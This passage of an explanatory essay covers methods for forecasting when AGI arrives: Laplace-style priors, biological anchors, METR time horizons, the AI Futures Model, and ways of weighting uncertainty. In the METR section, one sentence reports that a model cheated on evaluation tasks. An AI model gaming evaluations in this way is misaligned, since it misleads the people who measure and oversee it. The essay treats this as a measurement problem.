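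| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 10/81 = 12% | 10/25 = 40% |
| 1/50 | 10/129 = 7.8% | 10/73 = 14% |
| 1/100 | 10/179 = 5.6% | 10/123 = 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 10/379 = 2.6% | 10/323 = 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 10/1079 = 0.9% | 10/1023 = 1.0% |

Moving the start date more than triples the estimate under Laplace's rule. It hardly changes the estimate when f = 1/300, because 56 extra failures are few compared with the 299 imaginary failures assumed at the start. For the same reason, 70 years of failed attempts are weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. Someone who started with an annual chance of 1 in 300 should have lowered it only to 1 in 370 after those 70 years. A very low forecast therefore has to come mainly from an initial belief that AGI would be extremely hard.

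Starting the count much earlier lowers the forecast only modestly if early years get less weight. People have been trying to automate their work since ancient times, so the count could begin in 5000 BC. Counting every year since then equally would lower Davidson's forecast for 2036 to about 0.2%, but a year of the Bronze Age contained far less technological progress than a recent one. When he weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counted as 139 to 220 trials. With f = 1/300, that lowered his 2021 figure from 4.2% to about 3%.

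### Counting research or computing power

Counting each calendar year as a trial also gives 1957, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. As an alternative, Davidson counts a trial each time the total AI research ever done, measured in researcher-years, grows by 1%. He uses percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required.

He sets f so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, gets the same forecast as before. He put the growth of AI research at about 11% a year, based on the number of papers, so each year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as it would in a typical field. If that pace held through 2036, the chance for the ten years after 2026 would be

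25 / (175 + 25 + 299) = 5.0%,

about twice the figure for calendar years. Faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances, which limits its effect. However many trials a year contains, if the number stays steady from 1956 onward, the answer can't exceed 10/80, which is the 12.5% from Gott's rule. To go higher, a forecaster has to start counting later or expect more trials per year in the future than in the past.

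Computing power can meet the second condition. Here Davidson counts a trial for each 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. On his assumptions, that amount grew by nearly 18 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, as chips got cheaper and budgets grew. It would grow by another three to six orders of magnitude by 2036, depending on whether the most expensive system cost $100 million or $100 billion. At the higher budget, trials would come faster than they did before 2020.

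He then had to estimate how many doublings of computing power are equivalent to one doubling of research. He chose about five, based on a single image-recognition benchmark. Better algorithms had cut the computing needed for it by a factor of 44 in seven years, while total research roughly doubled. With the higher budget and his central f, assuming ten doublings instead gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and assuming one gives 22%.

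These were Davidson's results in 2021 for AGI by the end of 2036:

| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The late start is 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. The central and high figures for computing power give half their weight to a late start, which is partly why they are higher. Davidson combined all three units, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. Compute-based models also estimate how much computing power AGI would need.

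### The reference class problem

Any event belongs to many classes, and the frequency of success differs between them. More data about each class does not solve this reference class problem, because the dispute is over which class to use. Davidson's most informative class alone allows values from 1/3000, his lower bound, to 1/50. Counting from 1956, these give probabilities from 0.3% to 7.8% for the ten years after 2026.

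Davidson's reviewers suggested other classes. One was ancient ambitions, such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would sharply lower f. Another was the time from the first idea of a technology to its realization, as with computers from Babbage to Turing. The list of eleven successes also has a selection effect, since people remember the fields that achieved their goals. He tried to allow for this in his cautious estimate, but had no count of the failures.

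The choice of unit raises the same difficulty, since nothing about AGI determines whether years, research or computing power should be counted. Dividing a given unit into smaller trials matters less. Laplace's rule gives AGI a 91% chance in the first ten years if each trial is a year and 99% if each is a month, but after 70 years without AGI, the forecasts for the next ten years are 12.3% and 12.5%. Davidson removes even this difference by setting f to match a chosen probability over a fixed period, such as 10% in the first 20 years.

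Averaging over the choices is one way to address both problems. Davidson gives each version of the rule an initial weight, then reduces the weight of those under which the failures so far were unlikely. Suppose a forecaster begins with equal weight on Laplace's rule and on f = 1/300, both counting years from 1956. The chance of 70 straight failures was 1/71, or 1.4%, under Laplace's rule and 81% under the other version. Laplace's rule therefore keeps less than 2% of the weight, and the combined forecast for the next ten years is 2.8%, compared with 7.5% for a simple average of the two forecasts.

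Averaging reduces the influence of extreme choices, but the forecaster still has to choose what to average. If the Laplace version starts counting in 2012 instead, there are only 14 failures, so it keeps about 8% of the weight and the combined forecast roughly doubles, to 5.5%. Davidson says he set his own initial weights by intuition.

### A starting point for other evidence

Davidson also replies that these numbers are only a starting point. They are the forecast of an imagined person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only annual figures on research and computing power, plus the news that AGI does not exist yet. Other evidence should then raise or lower that forecast. In 2021, Davidson thought the shortcomings of existing systems might rule out AGI before 2026, which by itself would have cut his 8% estimate to 4.6%.

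By the end of 2026, the person in isolation would have missed a great deal, including GPT-6 Astra. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and compute-based models already had central estimates in the 2030s early that year. Those estimates differ from a 2.6% chance by 2036 partly because the definitions differ, but much of the gap comes from evidence that Davidson deliberately left out.

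To move from 2.6% to 50% under Bayes' rule, a forecaster needs evidence that is 37 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. That ratio only has to be 7 for a forecaster who starts from Laplace's 12%, and 1.5 for one who starts from 40%. The starting point therefore matters little to a forecaster who thinks recent progress is overwhelming evidence, but one who finds it ambiguous will end up close to where they began.

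If people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as with the number of transistors on a chip, Davidson recommends extrapolating from those measurements instead of using this method. He also would not use it to forecast the date of a city on Mars, because there would be obvious signs long beforehand.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

All these calculations take the number of failures as given. For AGI, the count of 70 assumes that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2026. Eddy Keming Chen and others would deny this, because they think AGI, as they define it, already exists.

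A forecaster who accepts several definitions can use the weighting rule for sharpenings. Suppose they put 30% of the weight on definitions that AI has already met, and use the 2.6% chance from Davidson's central f for the rest. The probability of "AGI by the end of 2036" is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.026, or about 32%. Replacing the 2.6% with Laplace's 12% raises the total only to 39%. The weight on definitions that AI has already met matters more here than the choice between the two priors.

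The method barely distinguishes easy definitions from hard ones when AI has met neither. The formula gives the automation of remote work and the automation of all work the same probability unless the forecaster changes f or the start date. Davidson concedes that his judgments about f may not reflect small changes in the definition. The start date is equally debatable, since someone forecasting full automation of labor could reasonably start from the Industrial Revolution. With its traditional date of 1760, Laplace's rule gives 10/277, or 3.6%, instead of 12%, and historians do not agree on that date either.

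The method also counts each year as a complete failure, however much progress it brought. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the framework. A reader commenting on a forum copy objected that there is no clear-cut "first trial" to have a probability, and noted that an outcome might have some degree of "AGI-ness". Davidson accepts that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic, since AGI could hardly have arrived in 1957. He tested versions in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after about 50 years these versions gave annual chances within a factor of two of the simple model's. But they assume no knowledge of how many steps remain. A forecaster who thinks AI completed most of the steps between 2020 and 2026 has to account for that progress separately, because the formula counts those years as six more failures.

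## Estimates from trends and partial models

Forecasters who can measure progress toward AGI can extrapolate a trend instead of counting failures. They find a quantity that grows regularly, choose the level at which they expect AGI to arrive, and project when the quantity will reach that level.

Suppose a city has 500,000 people and grows by 3.5% a year, which doubles its population every 20 years. It should reach one million in 20 years. In general, if a quantity stands at x today, doubles in a period d and has to reach a threshold L, then

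time until the crossing = d × log2(L / x),

where log2(L / x) is the number of doublings still needed.

A forecast of when a city will become a "big city" depends on its growth rate and on L, the population that counts as big. The forecaster may be wrong about the growth rate, but each new census makes it clearer. No census can settle L, because "big city" is vague. At 2.3% growth a year, a city's population doubles in 30 years, so raising L from one million people to two million makes the forecast date 30 years later.

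A threshold can be uncertain even when the event is clearly defined. It is easy to check whether a company still employs programmers, but nobody knows what AI will score on a coding test when the last programmer leaves. Forecasters will learn that score if the event occurs, whereas with AGI they may still disagree afterward about which score marked its arrival.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used computing power to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, she estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it.

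Nobody knew the amount, so she took several estimates from biology and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | Computing needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | As much as a brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short feedback | Enough to train a network comparable to a brain, if it can learn from results within seconds | 20% |
| Neural network, medium feedback | The same, if results take longer to arrive | 30% |
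| Neural network, long feedback | The same, if results take longer still | 15% |
| Genome | Enough to train a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | As much as all animals' nervous systems did over evolutionary history | 10% |

The remaining 10% allowed for the possibility that none of these would be enough. The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that performs about 10^15 operations a second for about a billion seconds, or 10^24 operations in total. The evolution anchor is about 10^41 operations.

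Cotra then projected how much computing developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Until spending reached that cap, the combined effect would be to multiply the affordable amount by ten about every two and a half years. Getting from 10^24 to 10^41 would therefore take more than 40 years. Overall, she gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost an 80% chance by 2100.

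In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040. One reason was evidence that larger networks had kept improving without hitting a clear limit. Another was that she now pictured a lower threshold, AI that could automate AI research and so quickly bring about the rest. This second change would have moved the date even if AI had made no progress in those two years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had attacked this approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computing power so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs, just as an engineer could not work out an airliner's fuel consumption from how much a pigeon eats. The amount AI needs depends on what researchers know about building it, and one new idea could cut it enormously. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans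 Moravec had made a similar calculation in 1988 and expected computers to match the brain by about 2010. He also noted an old joke that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away, as Cotra's median roughly did.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued the anchors mainly as loose bounds. If training by brute force would work with as much computing as evolution used, new ideas could only bring the date forward. This is a reasonable defense of the claim that transformative AI will probably arrive this century, but it gives less support to the median of 2052, which depends on weights that Cotra set by judgment. By 2023, GPT-4 had used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations in training, more than the raw lifetime figure, without transforming the economy. That is evidence against the lowest anchor, though Cotra had added a margin for engineers being less efficient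 than biology. It doesn't help determine how to divide the weight among the other anchors.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit, tracks what AI can do rather than how much computing goes into it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take humans.

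The measurement starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

METR pays skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where nobody has finished a task, an expert estimates how long it would take. The AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

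chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 4-hour task, 50% on a 16-hour task and 20% on a 64-hour task. METR also reports the 80% horizon, which in this example is 4 hours.

METR plots each model's time horizon against its release date. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up, and *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts it at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The writer expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, made up a large share of computing spending and could no longer grow so fast.

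The figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, except those in the last row, which come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The intervals are METR's 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
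| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |

The last two intervals are wide because the set has too few tasks that are hard for these models. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that any estimate above 16 hours from this set is unreliable. The estimates are therefore sensitive to small choices in the analysis. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. In June 2026, METR could not produce a robust estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on tasks.

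*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title ends with the claim that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

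### One month or one year

Suppose one forecaster thinks AI will be able to automate software work once its 50% horizon reaches a month of human work, about 167 hours. Another sets the threshold at a year, or 2,000 hours. The second threshold is 12 times the first, and log2(12) is about 3.6, so reaching it takes about 3.6 more doublings. That is about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 25 months if it doubles every seven.

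Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, when METR published the Mythos Preview figure, the crossing dates are:

| Required horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work (3.4 doublings) | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| One year of work (7 doublings) | Late summer 2028 | Mid-2030 |

Errors in measuring the current horizon have a smaller effect. The ends of the Mythos Preview interval are 2.7 doublings apart, or 11 months at the faster rate. The difference between Opus 4.6's scores with and without the public tasks amounts to only three months. These errors shrink as METR adds longer tasks, but better measurements won't narrow the gap between the two forecasters' thresholds.

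The straight line behind the table could also bend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the fast growth around then may be due more to the tasks than to improvement in the models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does, so the shape of a curve on any of them can mislead.

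### What horizon would be enough

METR warns that an AI with an 8-hour horizon can't do everything a professional does in a working day. Its contractors come to each task without context, as a new hire would, while an employee who knows the project is faster. The tasks also have clear goals and rarely involve other people. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that the human times come from a very small sample, drawn largely from METR staff's contacts. Any resulting bias would matter most if it differed between short and long tasks. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, the trend would have the same slope and each crossing date would move by one doubling time.

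The type of work makes a larger difference. In another note, METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons for both software and computer use double every four months, computer use is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years, behind. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. A forecaster who defines AGI as automating software engineering can use METR's curve more or less directly, but one who includes every remote job or every physical task needs other curves, which have far fewer data points.

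The horizon is shorter on real projects inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on that work was at most a few hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Forecasts extrapolated from METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 33-fold gap means it would reach any given threshold about 20 months later.

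Naam argues that the delay will be longer because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. OpenAI's figures for harder tasks show faster growth. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. The horizon at the 23% success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. Which trend a forecaster should follow depends on how often an AI may fail before someone has to check all its work, and that failure rate is also part of the threshold.

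In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capability. The index shows which models are ahead, but a forecaster would still need to know what score corresponds to an employee's work being acceptable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made a similar point about METR's first time-horizon results in 2025, which many readers took to mean that AGI would arrive within five years. The trend was real, but nothing in the study linked a particular time horizon to the replacement of most workers.

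In the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member guessed that the time horizon on software tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. If so, a forecaster who set the threshold at a month of work will soon be able to test it by checking whether software companies still need programmers.

### The AI 2027 model and its critic

The best-known forecasts based on METR's measure come from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027 and superintelligence follows by early 2028 (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*). One of the models behind the scenario extrapolated the time horizon to the level of a "superhuman coder" and gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

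In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal objected to this curve in particular in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. If the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the second takes 4.5 months, the third 4.05, and so on.

| Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
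| 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| 40 | 200 months | 49 months |
| Infinitely many | Never | 50 months |

On the shrinking curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months whatever its starting point. A model whose horizon today was a millionth as long would need 20 more doublings to reach the threshold, but they would add less than a year and a half. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve and the length of the first doubling, and hardly at all on current abilities or the threshold. Titotal argued that the choice of this curve had little justification and that the curve fitted past horizons badly. METR's own analysis supports the second criticism, since a steady exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

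Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected errors, but defended the curve. If an AI that beats people at tasks of every length is possible, its horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point. It may also be easier to go from one-year tasks to two-year tasks than from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks, because one-year and two-year tasks require mostly the same skills. These arguments make it plausible that growth will eventually be faster than exponential, but they give no reason to expect each doubling to take 10% less time, or to expect the change to begin in 2025. Titotal also thought that people should not base major decisions on models this weak. The authors replied that people will act on some view of AI timelines anyway, and that an explicit model can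 at least be corrected.

### The AI Futures Model

The project released a rebuilt version, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is easier to judge than AGI, although its definition depends on a choice that no company is likely to face. A later part of the model covers the period from AC to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

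The model uses effective compute, which is the computing power spent on training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. One simulated history goes roughly like this:

1. Computing power and the number of human researchers grow along projected paths.
2. Researchers use both to make the software more efficient, so effective compute grows faster than computing power alone.
3. As effective compute rises, AI does more of the coding, which speeds up the research in step 2.
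4. When effective compute reaches the required level, AC has arrived.

The forecaster gives a range for each uncertain input, such as how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. The computer draws a value from each range, simulates the history that follows, and repeats this many times. The forecast probability that AC arrives by a given year is the share of simulated histories in which it has arrived by then.

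The original version set the required level in step 4 by extrapolating METR's horizon to the length that would correspond to AC. The authors came to see this as a serious weakness because they did not know what that length was, or whether any finite length would be enough, and they disagreed about how sharply the horizon would curve upward.

In summer 2026 they added two other ways to set the level. One is the revenue of the leading AI company, which they extrapolate to a guess at what such a company would earn once it had AC. The other, which gets the most weight, is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median inputs for a simplified version are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus 1 therefore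 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Input changed | Months until AC |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift at AC is 32, as in the full model's median case | 25 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 |

Here the forecast depends much less on the threshold than on the current value, which researchers can in principle measure. This is an improvement over the time horizon, but the measurements differ. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic employees gave answers that averaged 4, though they may well overestimate how much faster they work.

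Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test influential models of this kind, because few have done so. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions one step toward such testing, a METR researcher's simplified version of the AI Futures Model.

### Why the dates moved

The project has revised its forecast three times since *AI 2027*. The model rebuilt in December 2025 put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of a story in The Guardian, describes the forecast as moving from 2027 to the early 2030s. That overstates the change in Kokotajlo's beliefs, because 2027 was the team's most likely year, not its median. Kokotajlo said the team's estimates had already been later than 2027 when it published the scenario, and were now a little later still.

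Progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, but the authors attributed most of the change in the model's output to their decision to assume that AI speeds up research much less before coding is fully automated. Someone who saw only the two dates might have concluded that AI had stalled in 2025, when METR's measured horizons actually grew faster than before.

In the first-quarter 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. New evidence probably explains more of this move, because the model kept the same basic structure and, in the months before, METR had estimated faster growth and recorded a horizon for Opus 4.6 twice as long as the previous leader's.

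The summer update changed the method substantially but made the dates only slightly earlier, the reverse of the December update. Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating uplift, revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same answer, and became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They say they tried not to look at the results before choosing inputs, but admit they may have leaned toward their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his inputs for it. Brendan Halstead, another author, thought the output was overconfident and lowered the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60%.

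The summer update also specified that the dates are for when each milestone would arrive if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or voluntary slowdown. Some of the authors had already assumed this, but the project's documents had implied the opposite. The old and new medians may therefore be forecasts of different events.

A forecaster can estimate how much of a revision comes from new evidence by putting the new data into the old model and seeing how far the date moves. The rest of the revision comes from the new model. Outsiders can do this too because the project publishes its models, but a single headline median doesn't show this split.

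According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported on November 5 that the capability scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that many people moved their timelines earlier in response, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam describes, think that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

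In the same report, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Using that figure as today's uplift in Kokotajlo's simple calculation would leave only four months until AC. But it shouldn't be used directly, because it comes from informal polls and interviews and covers all of the employees' work, while the calculation needs the speedup in coding. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people randomly assigned to the newer model Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8. That figure doesn't fit the calculation either, because the pilot compared two models on a single task and didn't measure the uplift over working without AI.

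## Combining uncertainty about definitions, models and steps

Kokotajlo's figure of 21 months gives the timing of one event, the Automated Coder, under one set of assumptions. Someone forecasting "AGI by 2035" usually has several precise definitions of AGI in mind and more than one model of how AI progresses. A grid with a row for each definition and a column for each model combines these into one probability.

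### A grid of definitions and models

The numbers below are invented. The forecaster considers two models equally likely. In the fast model, AI greatly speeds up AI research, and in the slow one, a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it back. The weights represent how people use the word "AGI".

| Sharpening | Weight | Chance by 2035, fast model | Chance by 2035, slow model | Average |
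|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do any remote job | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Machines can do every task, including physical ones | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Machines have taken over most jobs | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.225 |
| Weighted average | | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.435 |

To get the overall probability, multiply each cell by the weight of its sharpening and the probability of its model, then add up the results:

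P(by t) = sum of w(d) × P(model m) × P(event d by t, if m is right) = 0.435.

A forecaster who put 0.435 in every cell would report the same number, but would have no reason to care which model is right or what "AGI" means. The variance of the cells shows the difference. It is the average squared distance between the cells and 0.435, with each cell counted by its weight and the probability of its model. Here it is 0.091, and it splits into three parts:

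- **Models.** The column averages, 0.68 and 0.19, are each 0.245 away from 0.435. Squaring that gives 0.060, or 66% of the variance.
- **Definitions.** The row averages are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.225. Their weighted squared distance from 0.435 averages 0.028, or 31%.
- **Interaction.** The remaining 0.003, or 3%, arises because the choice of model matters more for some definitions than for others. The two models are 0.6 apart on remote jobs but only 0.35 apart on job losses.

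Learning which model is right would therefore remove about two-thirds of the spread on average, and settling the definition would remove just under a third. But settling the definition may take only a short conversation with whoever asked the question, so the forecaster should do that first. The next step is to look for evidence about which model is right, such as better measurements of how much AI speeds up research.

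Doing both would still leave a lot of doubt, because the probabilities in most cells are far from 0 and 1. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance of the answer is 0.435 × 0.565, or 0.246. The spread between cells accounts for only 37% of that, and the rest is chance within the cells, such as the fast model's even odds that machines will be able to do every task.

The shares also depend on the date. Suppose the fast model gives 0.99, 0.8 and 0.6 for 2060, and the slow one gives 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. Definitions now account for 66% of the spread between cells and models for 23%. Both models give a high probability that AI will be able to do any remote job by then, so it matters more whether that counts as AGI.

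### The same method in climate projection

Climate scientists split their uncertainty in the same way. *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) uses twenty-first-century temperature predictions from 15 climate models, each run under three scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. It divides the variance in these predictions into model uncertainty, scenario uncertainty and internal variability, which is the climate's natural fluctuation and can hide a warming trend for a decade or so.

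For the next decade, internal variability made up 40% to 60% of the uncertainty in most regions. For the fourth decade ahead, differences between models were the largest source almost everywhere. By the ninth decade, the emissions scenario was the largest source over much of the globe, although it made very little difference in the first 30 years.

Hawkins and Sutton asked what funding for climate science could achieve. Research can improve the models, and good measurements of the oceans can reduce the uncertainty from internal variability in forecasts for about the next decade. Climate science cannot reduce scenario uncertainty, because that depends on what people choose to emit. Definitions of AGI are similar, since people choose them too.

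Hawkins and Sutton used the 15 models that happened to be available, and they acknowledge that these probably did not cover the full range consistent with past observations. Two models are even less likely to cover the full range for AGI. If both rest on the same mistake, they may agree closely, and the variance split will show little model uncertainty when there is a great deal.

### When the argument itself may be unsound

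Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a way to allow for mistakes of this kind. They point out that a calculated probability of an event is really the probability of the event *if the argument behind the calculation is sound*. If X is the event and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe from the flawed case alone, so the reader's probability should be about a thousand times the report's figure.

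One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example. In a talk, a physicist named Mangano put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster below 10^−40. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that his reasoning was wrong, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was, the total chance of disaster would be 10^−12. Changing his original figure to 10^−30 or 10^−50 would make no practical difference to that total.

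AGI forecasts are rarely that extreme, but the arguments behind them are much less reliable than those in particle physics. In the table below, the forecaster thinks a model has an 80% chance of being sound and gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance if the model is unsound.

| The model's probability | Probability after allowing for an unsound model |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40% = 8.8% |
| 43.5% | 0.8 × 43.5% + 0.2 × 40% = 42.8% |
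| 99% | 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 40% = 87.2% |

Allowing for the possibility that the model is wrong barely changes the middle estimate. But when the model's estimate is 1%, that possibility accounts for more than nine-tenths of the final probability, and when it is 99%, for more than nine-tenths of the remaining chance that AGI does not arrive. At either extreme, checking whether the model is sound matters more than improving its calculations.

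To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues suggest separately judging the background theory, the model built from it, and the calculations. A forecaster might give a 95% chance that AI keeps improving as computing power grows, an 85% chance that a particular model describes this well enough, and a 99% chance that the code has no serious error. Multiplying these gives a P(A) of about 80%. The 99% may be too high, since even in hospitals, where a mistake can kill someone, staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong.

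P(X | not A) is usually harder to estimate. One can use a forecast that does not depend on the argument, such as one based on how long people have tried to build AGI without success. A second, independent argument also helps, because the two are less likely to both be wrong.

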